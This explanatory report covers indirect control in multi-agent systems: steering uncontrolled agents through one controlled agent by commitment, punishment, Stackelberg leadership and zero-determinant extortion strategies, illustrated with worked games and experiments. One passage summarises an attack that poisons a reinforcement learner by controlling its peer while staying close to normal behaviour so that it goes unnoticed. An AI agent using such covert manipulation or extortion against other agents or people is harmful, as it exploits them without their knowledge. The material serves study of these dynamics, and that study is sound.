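# Indirect control in multi-agent systems: changing how other agents behave through one controlled agent

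## Controlled agents, uncontrolled agents and what counts as indirect control

Indirect control in a multi-agent system means changing how some agents behave by choosing how another agent behaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisational boundaries, defines a multi-agent system as one in which two or more agents operate and can affect what the others do or know. The definition also fits drivers, traders and warehouse robots. The agents often have different owners, so a person who cares how the whole system runs may have full authority over one agent and none over the others.

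*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) illustrates the problem with a warehouse. A designer builds robots to run the warehouse, sets traffic rules for everyone who uses it, and requires them to return every tool to its place. Robots built by other people follow these rules when they come to fetch equipment, and the warehouse works well. Then a new designer, under pressure from his bosses to improve performance, programs his robot to save time by leaving tools wherever it last used them. The first designer can reprogram his own robots but not the new one.

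In this story, the first designer is the *interested party*, the person or organisation that wants other agents to behave in a certain way and acts through the agents it controls. His robots are *controlled agents* because he chooses their strategies. The newcomer's robot is an *uncontrolled agent* because the first designer cannot set its strategy, goals or way of learning.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

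Game theory provides terms for describing what such an agent will do. A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff function for each agent, which gives its reward for every combination of actions. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a small example in which two agents must each pick one of two service providers, such as machines or communication lines, one fast and one slow. An agent alone on the fast provider earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If both pick the same provider, its speed halves, so they earn 3 each on the fast one and 2 each on the slow one.

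| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

An agent's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If agent 1 is on the fast provider, agent 2 gets 3 by joining it and 4 by choosing the slow one, so slow is its best response. If agent 1 is on the slow provider, agent 2's best response is fast, which gives it 6 instead of 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. This game has two equilibria without randomisation, each with one agent on the fast provider and the other on the slow one. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the fast provider, and the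 table doesn't determine which will occur.

A third equilibrium uses *mixed strategies*, which are probability distributions over an agent's actions. If agent 1 picks fast with probability p, agent 2 expects 3p + 6(1 − p) from fast and 4p + 2(1 − p) from slow. These are equal when p is 0.8. By symmetry, when both agents pick fast with probability 0.8, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Each earns 3.6 on average, less than even the worse-off agent earns when they choose different providers, and they choose the same provider 68 per cent of the time. An interested party that wants less congestion therefore has a reason to move the agents away from this equilibrium.

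The definition of an equilibrium doesn't specify how agents reach one. Game theory's rational agent knows the table and works out a best response, but a learning agent may have no information about the table. A reinforcement learner, the most common kind in this literature, tries actions, tracks the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. If a reinforcement learner takes the place of agent 2 while agent 1 always plays fast, it will receive 3 each time it plays fast and 4 each time it plays slow, until it settles on slow. It ends up behaving like the rational agent, but it takes longer, loses some reward along the way, and may never detect that another agent exists.

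### From uncontrollable events to uncontrolled agents

Brafman and Tennenholtz call a system *partially controlled* when its designer directly controls some of its agents but not others. The design problem is to make all the agents behave appropriately by designing only the controlled ones.

They took the distinction from control engineering, where it applied to events. A discrete event system changes state abruptly, at generally unpredictable times, and these changes are its events. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives factory examples such as a machine breaking down or accepting a part. Control theory for such systems dates from the early 1980s, and its basic idea was to sort events into controllable and uncontrollable ones (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*). A supervisor, meaning a controller that observes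 the sequence of events, can prevent controllable events. Uncontrollable events happen by chance or through the system's own workings, so the supervisor has to choose which controllable events to block so that the system stays within its specification whatever else occurs. A good supervisor also blocks as little as it can, since blocking everything would often meet the specification without letting the system do anything useful.

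An uncontrolled agent, such as the newcomer's robot, differs from an uncontrolled event, such as a breakdown, because the agent or its designer has aims that a controller can use. If an agent is known to maximise its expected payoff, or to follow a particular learning algorithm, the controller can predict its response to a given behaviour and choose the behaviour that brings about the response it wants. Brafman and Tennenholtz study these two kinds of uncontrolled agent, expected-payoff maximisers and reinforcement learners. They also note that controlling an agent means choosing its actions, which does not guarantee the outcome. For example, a robot can run its program faithfully and still fail to move forward when instructed to.

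The concept is still in use. In *Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) split the agents of a Markov game (a game that moves through a series of states as the agents act) into controllable and uncontrollable ones. They require the uncontrollable agents' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium given what the controllable ones do, and ask how many agents a designer should control and how those agents should act. They tested this on New York City taxi data, where the problem was to reposition drivers to meet demand, and controlled agents helped only when the total number of agents was within certain ranges. The designer pays to bring agents under control and adjusts their rewards, but doesn't pay the remaining drivers or change their goals, so the model still falls within the scope of this report.

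### The test for indirect control

The line between indirect control and its neighbours is easiest to draw with a little notation. Let U₂(a₁, a₂) be agent 2's payoff when agent 1 takes action a₁ and agent 2 takes a₂. If agent 1 plays a mixed strategy x, agent 2 expects to earn

Σ x(a₁) · U₂(a₁, a₂)

from action a₂, where the sum runs over agent 1's actions. Someone who wants agent 2 to prefer a different action can change U₂ or change x. Indirect control changes x and leaves U₂ as it was.

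The interested party exercises indirect control when four conditions hold. The uncontrolled agents keep their payoff functions. The rules of the game stay the same. These rules cover the actions open to each agent, the order of moves, the outcome of each combination of actions, and who observes what. Any agent that learns keeps its learning rule, the procedure by which it turns experience into its next choice. The interested party influences the other agents only through the controlled agent's actions and messages.

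A payment, a fine or an added reward does not count as indirect control, because it changes U₂. These are all called *direct incentives*. Rule design does not count either. In mechanism design, the branch of economics behind auctions and voting schemes, a central body defines the interaction from the start, which someone who merely owns one of the bidders cannot do. *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks* (Zhu and Başar, 2024) lists incentives, the flow of information and the structure of the network connecting the agents as the levers of a designer who stands above them. The paper illustrates how powerful network structure can be with the Braess paradox, in which extra roads make congestion worse because every driver re-optimises his own route. A planner who closes a road changes how thousands of people drive without paying them, but this is redesign of the environment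 because the drivers lose an action they used to have.

Influencing an agent through information can mean either changing the rules of the game or making a move within them. An outsider who edits the sensor readings that reach a self-driving car changes the rules, because the edit alters what the car observes. A controlled agent that sends a misleading message is only making a move if the game already contains the channel it uses.

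### One game, two methods

An interested party might want the agents in the two-provider example to stop colliding. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, this party controls no agent and cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and its promises are credible because it has a reputation for keeping its word.

The interested party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both agents pick the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. This raises agent 1's payoff in the top left cell of the table from 3 to 13, and agent 2's payoff in the bottom right cell from 2 to 12. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 rather than 4 if agent 2 picks fast, and 6 rather than 2 if agent 2 picks slow. Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whatever agent 1 does,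 getting 4 rather than 3 if agent 1 picks fast, and 12 rather than 6 if agent 1 picks slow. So agent 1 picks the fast provider and agent 2 picks the slow one, and the interested party gets this outcome without having to pay either agent.

This is an instance of *k-implementation*, where k is the most that the interested party will have to pay when the agents respond rationally to its promises. The method assumes only that agents avoid *dominated* strategies, those for which some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in a finite game where every agent has at least two strategies, the price of a particular outcome is the sum of the most that each agent could gain by deviating from it alone. The price is therefore zero if and only if the outcome is an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium.

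Now suppose the interested party offers no money but controls agent 1. It commits agent 1 to the fast provider, meaning that it fixes this choice in advance and agent 2 knows or can learn it. Agent 2 earns 4 on slow and 3 on fast, so it chooses slow. The outcome is the same as before, with payoffs of 6 and 4, and the original payoff table is unchanged.

The promises make slow better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 2 can ignore agent 1. Under the commitment, slow is better only if agent 2 thinks agent 1 is more than 80 per cent likely to be on the fast provider, the same 0.8 as in the mixed equilibrium. If agent 2 has not heard of the commitment, or doubts it, it may choose the fast provider and leave both agents with 3.

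The two methods also differ in which outcomes they can secure. Suppose the interested party owns the fast provider and wants both agents to use it. Each agent gains 1 by leaving that arrangement, so by the formula an outsider can secure it with payments totaling 2, and this time the outsider actually has to pay. A party that controls only agent 1 cannot secure it, because the more reliably agent 1 uses the fast provider, the more reason agent 2 has to avoid it.

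### Punishment as a hard case

Punishment is a harder case for the test. Suppose agent 2 chooses first in the same game, and agent 1 sees that choice before making its own. The interested party announces that agent 1 will take the fast provider whichever one agent 2 takes. Agent 2 could have hoped for 6 from the fast provider, but it would now get 3 there, because agent 1 would join it, and 4 from the slow one. If agent 2 believes the announcement, it picks the slow provider.

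The threat has cut the payoff that agent 2 can realise from the fast provider in half. Its payoff function is untouched: the table always contained a 3 for sharing the fast provider, and the interested party has merely arranged for that cell to come up. Brafman and Tennenholtz define punishment in just this way, as the payoff an agent would have had under the desired behaviour minus the payoff it gets under the behaviour that occurred. Here that is 4 − 3 = 1, a difference between two entries of one fixed table. By the test, then, punishment is indirect control. (How many agents must stand ready to punish, and when the threat is enough, belongs to "Threats and binding commitments".)

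A critic could object that calling only one of the fine and the threat an incentive is just bookkeeping. Suppose an outsider fines agent 2 three units for having the fast provider to itself, while agent 1 takes whatever agent 2 leaves free. Agent 2 again faces 3 on fast and 4 on slow, so its decision problem is the same as under the threat.

Much of the control theory literature supports the critic's view. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, analyse games in which a leader announces a strategy that depends on what a follower will do, and they describe the announcement as carrying an inducement, "incentives or threats". Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, report that control theorists often call the leader's strategy itself an incentive. They give an example in which a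 leader picks a number u and a follower picks a number v, each trying to keep a cost low. The leader's cost is (v − 5)² + u², so its ideal is u = 0 and v = 5. The follower's cost is u² + v² − uv. If the leader sets u = 0, the follower sets v = 0 and the leader's cost is 25. If the leader instead announces the rule u = 2v − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3v² − 30v + 100, which is lowest at v = 5, and the rule then gives u = 0, so the leader gets its ideal. The rule changes the cost of each of the follower's choices without changing the follower's cost function, and a critic can fairly argue that this is what an incentive does. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) still places such announced policies and incentives in a single tradition.

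The critic is right that a threat and a fine can give the follower the same choice, and both can be called incentives in the everyday sense. *Direct* incentives are worth keeping separate because the interested party has different powers in the two cases.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) compares changing rewards with controlling an agent, in a setting where the interested party is an attacker. The victim earns 1 if its action, a or b, matches its peer's, a sum r between 0 and 1 if it does nothing, and 0 otherwise. The peer normally plays a, so the victim learns to play a. The attacker wants doing nothing to be the victim's better choice by a margin ε. An attacker that can alter rewards can raise r to 1 + ε. An attacker that controls only the peer can select among the existing rewards or average them, but cannot set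 new ones. The best it can do is to have the peer play a and b with equal probability, which lowers the expected reward for matching to 0.5, so the attack works only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. In larger environments with many states, attacks that can change rewards without limit always succeed, while deciding whether control of the peer can succeed is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

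The other difference is credibility. Ho and colleagues point out that a severe penalty may also hurt the leader who imposes it, so the follower has reason not to believe the threat. The announcement in the provider game has this flaw. Once agent 2 has taken the fast provider, agent 1 gets 3 if it carries out the threat and follows agent 2 there, but 4 if it goes to the slow one. A fine needs somebody able to collect it and a promise of money needs a payer with funds, while a punishment needs an agent that will act against its own interest.

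The critic has one valid objection that the test does not fully resolve. Groot and colleagues list road tolls and electricity prices among the uses of these games. If a modeller treats the toll as one of the leader's moves, the driver's payoff function includes the toll from the start, so no toll ever changes that function and every payment would count as indirect control. The solution is partly a stipulation that modellers describe the game as it stood before the interested party began to act, and count any transfer of money or reward as a direct incentive, wherever it appears in the model. Under this rule, using a car to slow the traffic behind it is indirect control, while charging drivers a toll is a direct incentive.

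### What every method assumes

Steering other agents in this way depends on a model of how they choose. The commitment to the fast provider works if agent 2 best-responds. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that reasonable agents differ in how they choose, since some maximise the expected payoff, some maximise the worst-case payoff, and some minimise regret. If agent 2 maximises its worst-case payoff and doesn't know about the commitment, it will choose fast, which guarantees it 3, over slow, which guarantees only 2, and the two agents will collide. If it knows about the commitment, its worst case on slow rises to 4, so it chooses slow.

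*The controller's knowledge of the other agents* matters just as much. The interested party had to know that agent 2 earns more alone on the slow provider than sharing the fast one. If the true figure were 2.5 instead of 4, the same commitment would cause the congestion it was meant to prevent. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's study of teaching, the controlled agent knows the payoff function and recognises every action the learner takes, an assumption that few real settings satisfy. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* drops the corresponding assumption for direct incentives, so its principal does not know the other agents' utilities.

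The methods also differ in *what the others know of the controller*. Brafman and Tennenholtz make the punishing behaviour of their controlled agents unchangeable and common knowledge, because a threat can deter rational agents only if they know about it. Their learner doesn't need this knowledge. It perceives only its own payoffs, so the controlled agent needs time to shape its experience. The attacker in Mohammadi and colleagues' model relies on the other agent not knowing about the attack. The model penalises every departure from the peer's normal behaviour, so the best attack stays as close to that behaviour as possible.

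## Threats and binding commitments

A commitment changes what a reasoning agent expects the controlled agent to do, which may change the reasoning agent's own choice. The committed strategy can include actions that the controlled agent would rather avoid when the time comes. Much of the power of commitment comes from these actions, but they are also the main reason to doubt that the controlled agent will keep its commitment.

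### Punishing agents in a large population

Brafman and Tennenholtz model the warehouse and its rule-breaking newcomer as a repeated game in which two randomly chosen agents from a population play each round. The designer has set a *social law*, a rule for how agents should act, that maximizes the sum of the two players' payoffs. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

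| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

The law tells everyone to cooperate. A newcomer that knows the others obey can defect and earn 10 per meeting instead of 2.

To remove the temptation, the designer turns some of the controlled agents into punishers. A punisher cooperates with agents that keep the law and tries to minimise the payoff of any agent that has broken it. Brafman and Tennenholtz find the harshest punishment by building a second game, the *projected game*. It has the same actions as the original, but the punisher's payoff is the negative of the target's. This makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Here the punisher gets −2 if both cooperate, −10 if only the target defects, 10 if only the punisher defects, and 5 if both defect.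 The punisher does better by defecting whatever the target does. The target then defects too, since it would rather lose 5 than 10, so it earns −5 at the equilibrium of the projected game.

The harshest possible punishment holds the target to its equilibrium payoff of −5. If the punisher plays its equilibrium strategy, the target cannot earn more than this, by the definition of an equilibrium. If the punisher plays anything else, the target can still play its own equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it at least −5 because the game is zero-sum.

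In some games the harshest punishment is a mixed strategy. In the two-provider game, the punisher uses its mix from the third equilibrium, choosing the fast provider with probability 0.8, which limits the target to 3.6 on average whichever provider it chooses. If the punisher always chose the same provider, the target could earn at least 4 by choosing the other.

Whether the threat deters deviation depends on the ratio of punishers to conformers, the agents that simply follow the law. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a deviator gains 8 when it meets a conformer (10 instead of 2) and loses 7 when it meets a punisher (−5 instead of 2). It is equally likely to meet any other agent, so the threat deters it only if 7p > 8c, where p is the number of punishers and c is the number of conformers. For example, if a deviator meets eight punishers and seven conformers once each, it earns 7 × 10 − 8 ×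 5 = 30, exactly what it would earn by cooperating. If nine of the 15 agents are punishers, it earns only 15, so the designer needs at least nine.

If the threat works, nobody deviates and the punishers never punish. The designer still has to build them, and they are more complicated than conformers because they must observe or hear about games they did not play in and switch strategies when they learn of a violation. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore look for laws that need fewer punishers. They change the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0, so that three outcomes share the highest total: both agents cooperate, or either one defects while the other cooperates. If the law requires both to cooperate, each can gain 10 by defecting. If it requires one role to defect and the other to cooperate, only the cooperating role can gain by deviating, and it gains only 5, from −10 to −5. Each agent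 averages 0 under either law if chance assigns the roles. By their condition for deterrence, however, punishers must make up more than two thirds of the other agents under the first law and more than one third under the second.

An interested party that uses its only controlled agent as a punisher can deter a deviator in the original game only if the deviator meets nobody else. If there is also one conformer, the deviator averages (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get by conforming. In a population of 1,000, it meets the punisher on average once in 999 rounds and averages about 9.98. To make deviation unprofitable, the punishment would have to lower its payoff by more than 8 × 998 = 7,984 per meeting, relative to conforming, and the payoff table contains no such punishment. A lone punisher could do better if it could seek out the deviator, or if the deviator needed something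 that only the punisher could provide, but random matching rules out both.

### The advantage of committing first

The controlled agent can also commit to taking the same action every time, as with the fast provider. In the next game, the controlled agent (the *leader*) picks U or D and the uncontrolled agent (the *follower*) picks L or R.

| | Follower picks L | Follower picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
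| **Leader picks D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U pays the leader one more than D in both columns, so if the two choose at the same time, the leader plays U. The follower expects this and plays L, and the leader earns 2. If the leader commits to D first, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R. The leader then earns 3 instead of 2, even though it has bound itself to an action that is worse for it in either column.

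The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy. If it plays U with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so it is willing to play R as long as p is at most one half. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 when p is one half. This maximum is the leader's *Stackelberg value*. An even mix leaves the follower indifferent between L and R, and the convention is to assume that it picks the action the leader prefers. A leader that doesn't trust this assumption can play U 49 per cent of the time and get 3.49.

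The even mix works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the result of each draw. If the follower could see each draw, it would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 2.5, less than it gets by committing to D. The mix gives the leader half a point more than committing to D, but the follower gets only 0.5, compared with 1 at the equilibrium or when the leader commits to D.

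The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who noticed the advantage of commitment in a model of two competing firms. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, credit Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) with the standard method for computing the best commitment. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's most profitable mix among those that make that action a best response. Each of these searches is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The method then keeps the most profitable mix overall. In the example, L is a best response when p is at least one half, which gives the leader at most 2, while R is a best response when p is at most one half, which gives the leader at most 3.5. With three players, computing the best commitment becomes NP-hard.

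Being able to commit never leaves the leader worse off than it would be in an equilibrium, because it can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy. This assumes that the follower knows the commitment, best-responds to it and breaks ties in the leader's favour. But commitment gains the leader nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the follower defects against any commitment and the leader can then do no better than defect too. Collina and colleagues show that the leader can do better when the game lasts several rounds and it commits to a program for playing all of them.

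Suppose two agents play 300 rounds with the payoffs most common in the literature. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without commitment, both agents defect in every round and earn 300 each. Neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The leader can instead commit to a schedule in which it defects for the first 200 rounds while the follower cooperates, and both cooperate for the last 100. If the follower ever departs from the schedule, the leader will defect until the end.

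A follower that refuses from the start earns 1 per round, or 300 in total. A follower that complies until the last round and then defects earns nothing for 200 rounds and 3 × 99 + 5 = 302 over the last 100, which is the most it can earn. The leader then gets 5 × 200 + 3 × 99 = 1,297, an average of 4.32 per round. Since the follower can always secure 1 per round by defecting, no schedule could bring the leader's average above 13/3, or about 4.33. The order of the rounds matters because the follower must have something to lose at every stage, so Collina and colleagues put its worst rounds first and add "treats" at the end.

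A commitment may not produce the behaviour the interested party designed it for if it is too complicated for the follower to respond to well. Collina and colleagues prove that finding the best response to a leader's program is computationally hard in general, even when the program runs quickly. They therefore construct leader programs whose best responses are easy to compute.

### Tying one player's score to the other's

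The leader's schedule above depends on the follower's rationality. If the follower is stubborn, the leader loses the surplus it hoped for. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced a family of strategies, called *zero-determinant strategies*, for the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player that uses one forces a linear relation between its own average score and the other player's, however the other player acts.

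The strategies depend only on the outcome of the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Press and Dyson give the example (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The player that uses it is called the extortioner here, and x and y are the payoffs of the extortioner and the other player in a round.

| Last round | x, y | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change from last round | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
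|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is the extortioner's probability of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The last column is the extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, minus three times the other player's surplus. The extortioner wants this difference to average zero, so that its surplus is three times the other player's on average. In every row, the last column is exactly 26 times the fourth, and the rest of the derivation follows from this.

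Let c(t) be the probability that the extortioner cooperates in round t. Because the match holds in every row, it also holds on average, whatever the other player does:

c(t + 1) − c(t) = expected value of [(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)] / 26 in round t

When these equations are summed over N rounds, the intermediate terms on the left cancel, leaving c(N + 1) − c(1). This difference lies between −1 and 1 because both terms are probabilities, so the expected total of (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) stays between −26 and 26 however long the game lasts. The expected average per round therefore approaches zero as N grows, which means that in the long run the extortioner's average surplus is three times the other player's.

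This short proof follows Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson instead treated the game as a chain of random transitions between the four outcomes and wrote the long-run scores as determinants, which are numbers computed from a square table. The extortioner alone controls one column of the table and can make the determinant zero by making that column proportional to another, which is why such strategies are called zero-determinant. Earlier proofs assumed that the long-run averages settle down. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, drops that assumption and shows that for every such strategy the total deviation from its rule stays below a constant. The constant is 26 here, so after 1,000 rounds the average deviation is at most 0.026.

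A player facing this strategy does best by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, the frequency at which it switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. The other player gets 3 in those 7 rounds and 0 in the other 4, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in the 7 rounds and 5 in the 4, an average of 41/11, or 3.73. Their surpluses over the mutual defection payoff of 1 are 10/11 and 30/11, the 1:3 ratio that the strategy enforces. The cooperator earns far less than the 3 it would get from a fair partner, but if it always defects, both players end up with 1.

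The extortioner can choose any factor of 1 or more, because it can always scale down the changes in the fourth column until all four numbers are valid probabilities. A factor of 1 means equal scores. One strategy with that factor is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and which the next section discusses as a teaching method. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score rises towards 13/3 and the cooperator's falls towards 1, at which point the cooperator has no reason to cooperate. The leader in the 300-round game faced the same ceiling of 13/3, since in both cases the other player can secure 1 by defecting.

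Other applications combine the two ideas explicitly. In computer security, moving target defence means changing a system's configuration so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. A defender has an advantage when it commits to a strategy and the attacker plays its best response. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) uses zero-determinant strategies to pursue this advantage.

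Press and Dyson prove that an opponent cannot escape extortion by remembering more of the game than the extortioner does. Against a fixed short-memory player, any strategy that uses a long history gives the same average result as some strategy that remembers only as much as that player does.

### Controlling payoffs without controlling behaviour

The extortioner's guarantee concerns only the relation between the two players' scores, so it holds even if the other player defects forever. Both players then earn 1 and have zero surplus, which still satisfies the requirement that the extortioner's surplus be three times the other player's. The extortioner fixes the line on which the pair of scores must lie, and the other player's behaviour determines where on that line the pair falls.

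An even stronger form of payoff control gives the other player no reason to behave in any particular way. Press and Dyson show that one player can set the other's long-run score to any value between 1 and 3. To hold it at 2, Ueda uses the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). The other player then averages 2 whether it cooperates always, never or at random. An interested party that wanted cooperation would therefore not get it this way, despite having complete control of the other player's payoff.

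Press found this kind of strategy by accident. He recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a published discussion of the result, that his search program kept crashing because it assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. The points where it crashed all lay on a plane, and they turned out to be strategies that set the opponent's score. A player cannot set its own score this way. The only strategy that formally meets the condition is to repeat one's first move forever, and in practice this does not set the player's score.

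To control another player's behaviour, the interested party has to make that player's score depend on it. Extortion does this by tying the two players' scores together, so that the other player can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's too. Press and Dyson suggest a more flexible method, in which the controlled agent switches slowly among strategies that set the other player's score. It sets a high score when the other player's last 1,000 moves show any property it chooses to reward, and a low score when they do not. The switching has to be slow because the controlled agent learns what the other player is doing only by averaging over many rounds, and the other player may change in the meantime.

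Two players who both know the method could also use it to keep an agreement. Press describes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to the cooperative value of 3 and lowers that score for a while if its own drops. Neither gains by cheating, since neither can raise its own score.

### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what the opponent was or how long the game would last. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and each point was worth 10 cents. Half of the students faced one of two extortionate programs. The stronger program had a factor of 3, as in the example above, but used the probabilities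 (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0).

The other half faced *generous* programs, which enforce a line through the mutual-cooperation score of 3 instead of the mutual-defection score of 1. When scores fall below 3, a generous program loses more than its partner; the stronger one lost three points for each point its partner lost. Full cooperation was the best response to all four programs, so a payoff-maximising student would have cooperated throughout and let the extortioners outscore them.

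The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 per cent against generous programs. Under extortion, their cooperation barely rose over the game, and a third of them never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with only one of the 30 students facing a generous program. The strong extortioner beat its human opponents but earned only 19.2 cents per round, about half of the 37.3 possible in theory, while the strong generous program earned 23.7. The scores fitted the predicted lines reasonably well, so the programs controlled payoffs as the theorem predicts, but they did not influence the students' behaviour enough to make that control profitable.

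Hilbe and colleagues interpreted the refusals as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10 per cent less against the strong extortioner gave up 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's payoff by 2.9 cents. Slow learning could explain some of the resistance, but students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar monetary incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

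A second experiment shows when extortion does work. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against the two strong programs. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they were playing against a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.943 points and the generous program 2.263. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100, and over the final 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.127 points, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation.

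Neither condition was enough alone. The two programs' scores did not differ significantly against students who knew about the computer but played only 60 rounds. The generous program scored higher against students who didn't know, and its lead was larger after 500 rounds than after 60. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Knowing about the computer may also have made the commitment more believable, since there is little point in punishing a program to change its behavior, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Even in the best case, the extortioner scored well below its theoretical maximum of 3.73.

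### Extortion when strategies spread

A strategy that succeeds against one opponent can fail in a population where agents copy whatever earns most. In the discussion with Press and Dyson, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that as a successful strategy spreads through such a population, it increasingly meets itself. When two extortioners meet, neither earns a surplus, because each insists on a surplus several times the other's.

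Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations of this kind. Extortion did well when there were very few players, because a player then gains by doing better than its rivals even if everybody earns little. With their parameters, this advantage disappeared above about ten players. In larger populations, extortioners mainly helped cooperation to evolve. A population of permanent defectors can persist for a long time, but extortioners do no worse than the defectors around them, so they can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, extortioners are outperformed and replaced by win-stay, lose-shift, a cooperative strategy that cooperates when both players made the same move in the last round. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that selection also replaces extortioners with generous strategies, which resist being replaced themselves. Szolnoki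 and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, compare extortion to a Trojan horse on networks where players meet only their neighbours.

These results are evidence against extortion spreading through imitation. But an interested party's agent does not need to spread or to copy others. Its position is closer to another case Hilbe and colleagues studied, in which members of one population play only against members of another, as hosts do with the microbes living inside them. Neither population could extort the other when both adapted at the same speed. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts came to play extortionate strategies and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average, because the microbes did the adjusting. An agent whose strategy never changes is the extreme case of a slow adapter, but it loses this advantage if the other side also deploys a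 fixed extortioner.

Group size limits this power, as it limited the lone punisher's. In a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is then shared among all of them. An extortioner in this game tries to keep its surplus at a fixed multiple of the other players' combined surplus. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* finds that the upper limit on this multiple, where one exists, falls as the number of players grows.

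### Why carry out a costly threat?

The usual objection to all these methods is the credibility problem that weakened the threat in the provider game. Once the other agent has acted, carrying out the threat may only hurt the agent that made it. Game theorists therefore often require a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which every player's plan remains a best response at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. This requirement rules out the leader's schedule in the 300-round game, because the leader must cooperate in the last round even though defecting would give it a higher payoff.

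The objection is stronger for some commitments than for others. A punisher in Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma loses 5 if it defects against a defector and 10 if it cooperates, so in that meeting it would carry out the threat out of self-interest. Its promise to cooperate with law-abiding agents is doubtful, because it could gain 8 each time by breaking it. An extortioner has the same temptation once it has taught the other player to cooperate, because it could then defect and collect 5 in every round. For this reason, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund conclude that lasting extortion requires stubbornness.

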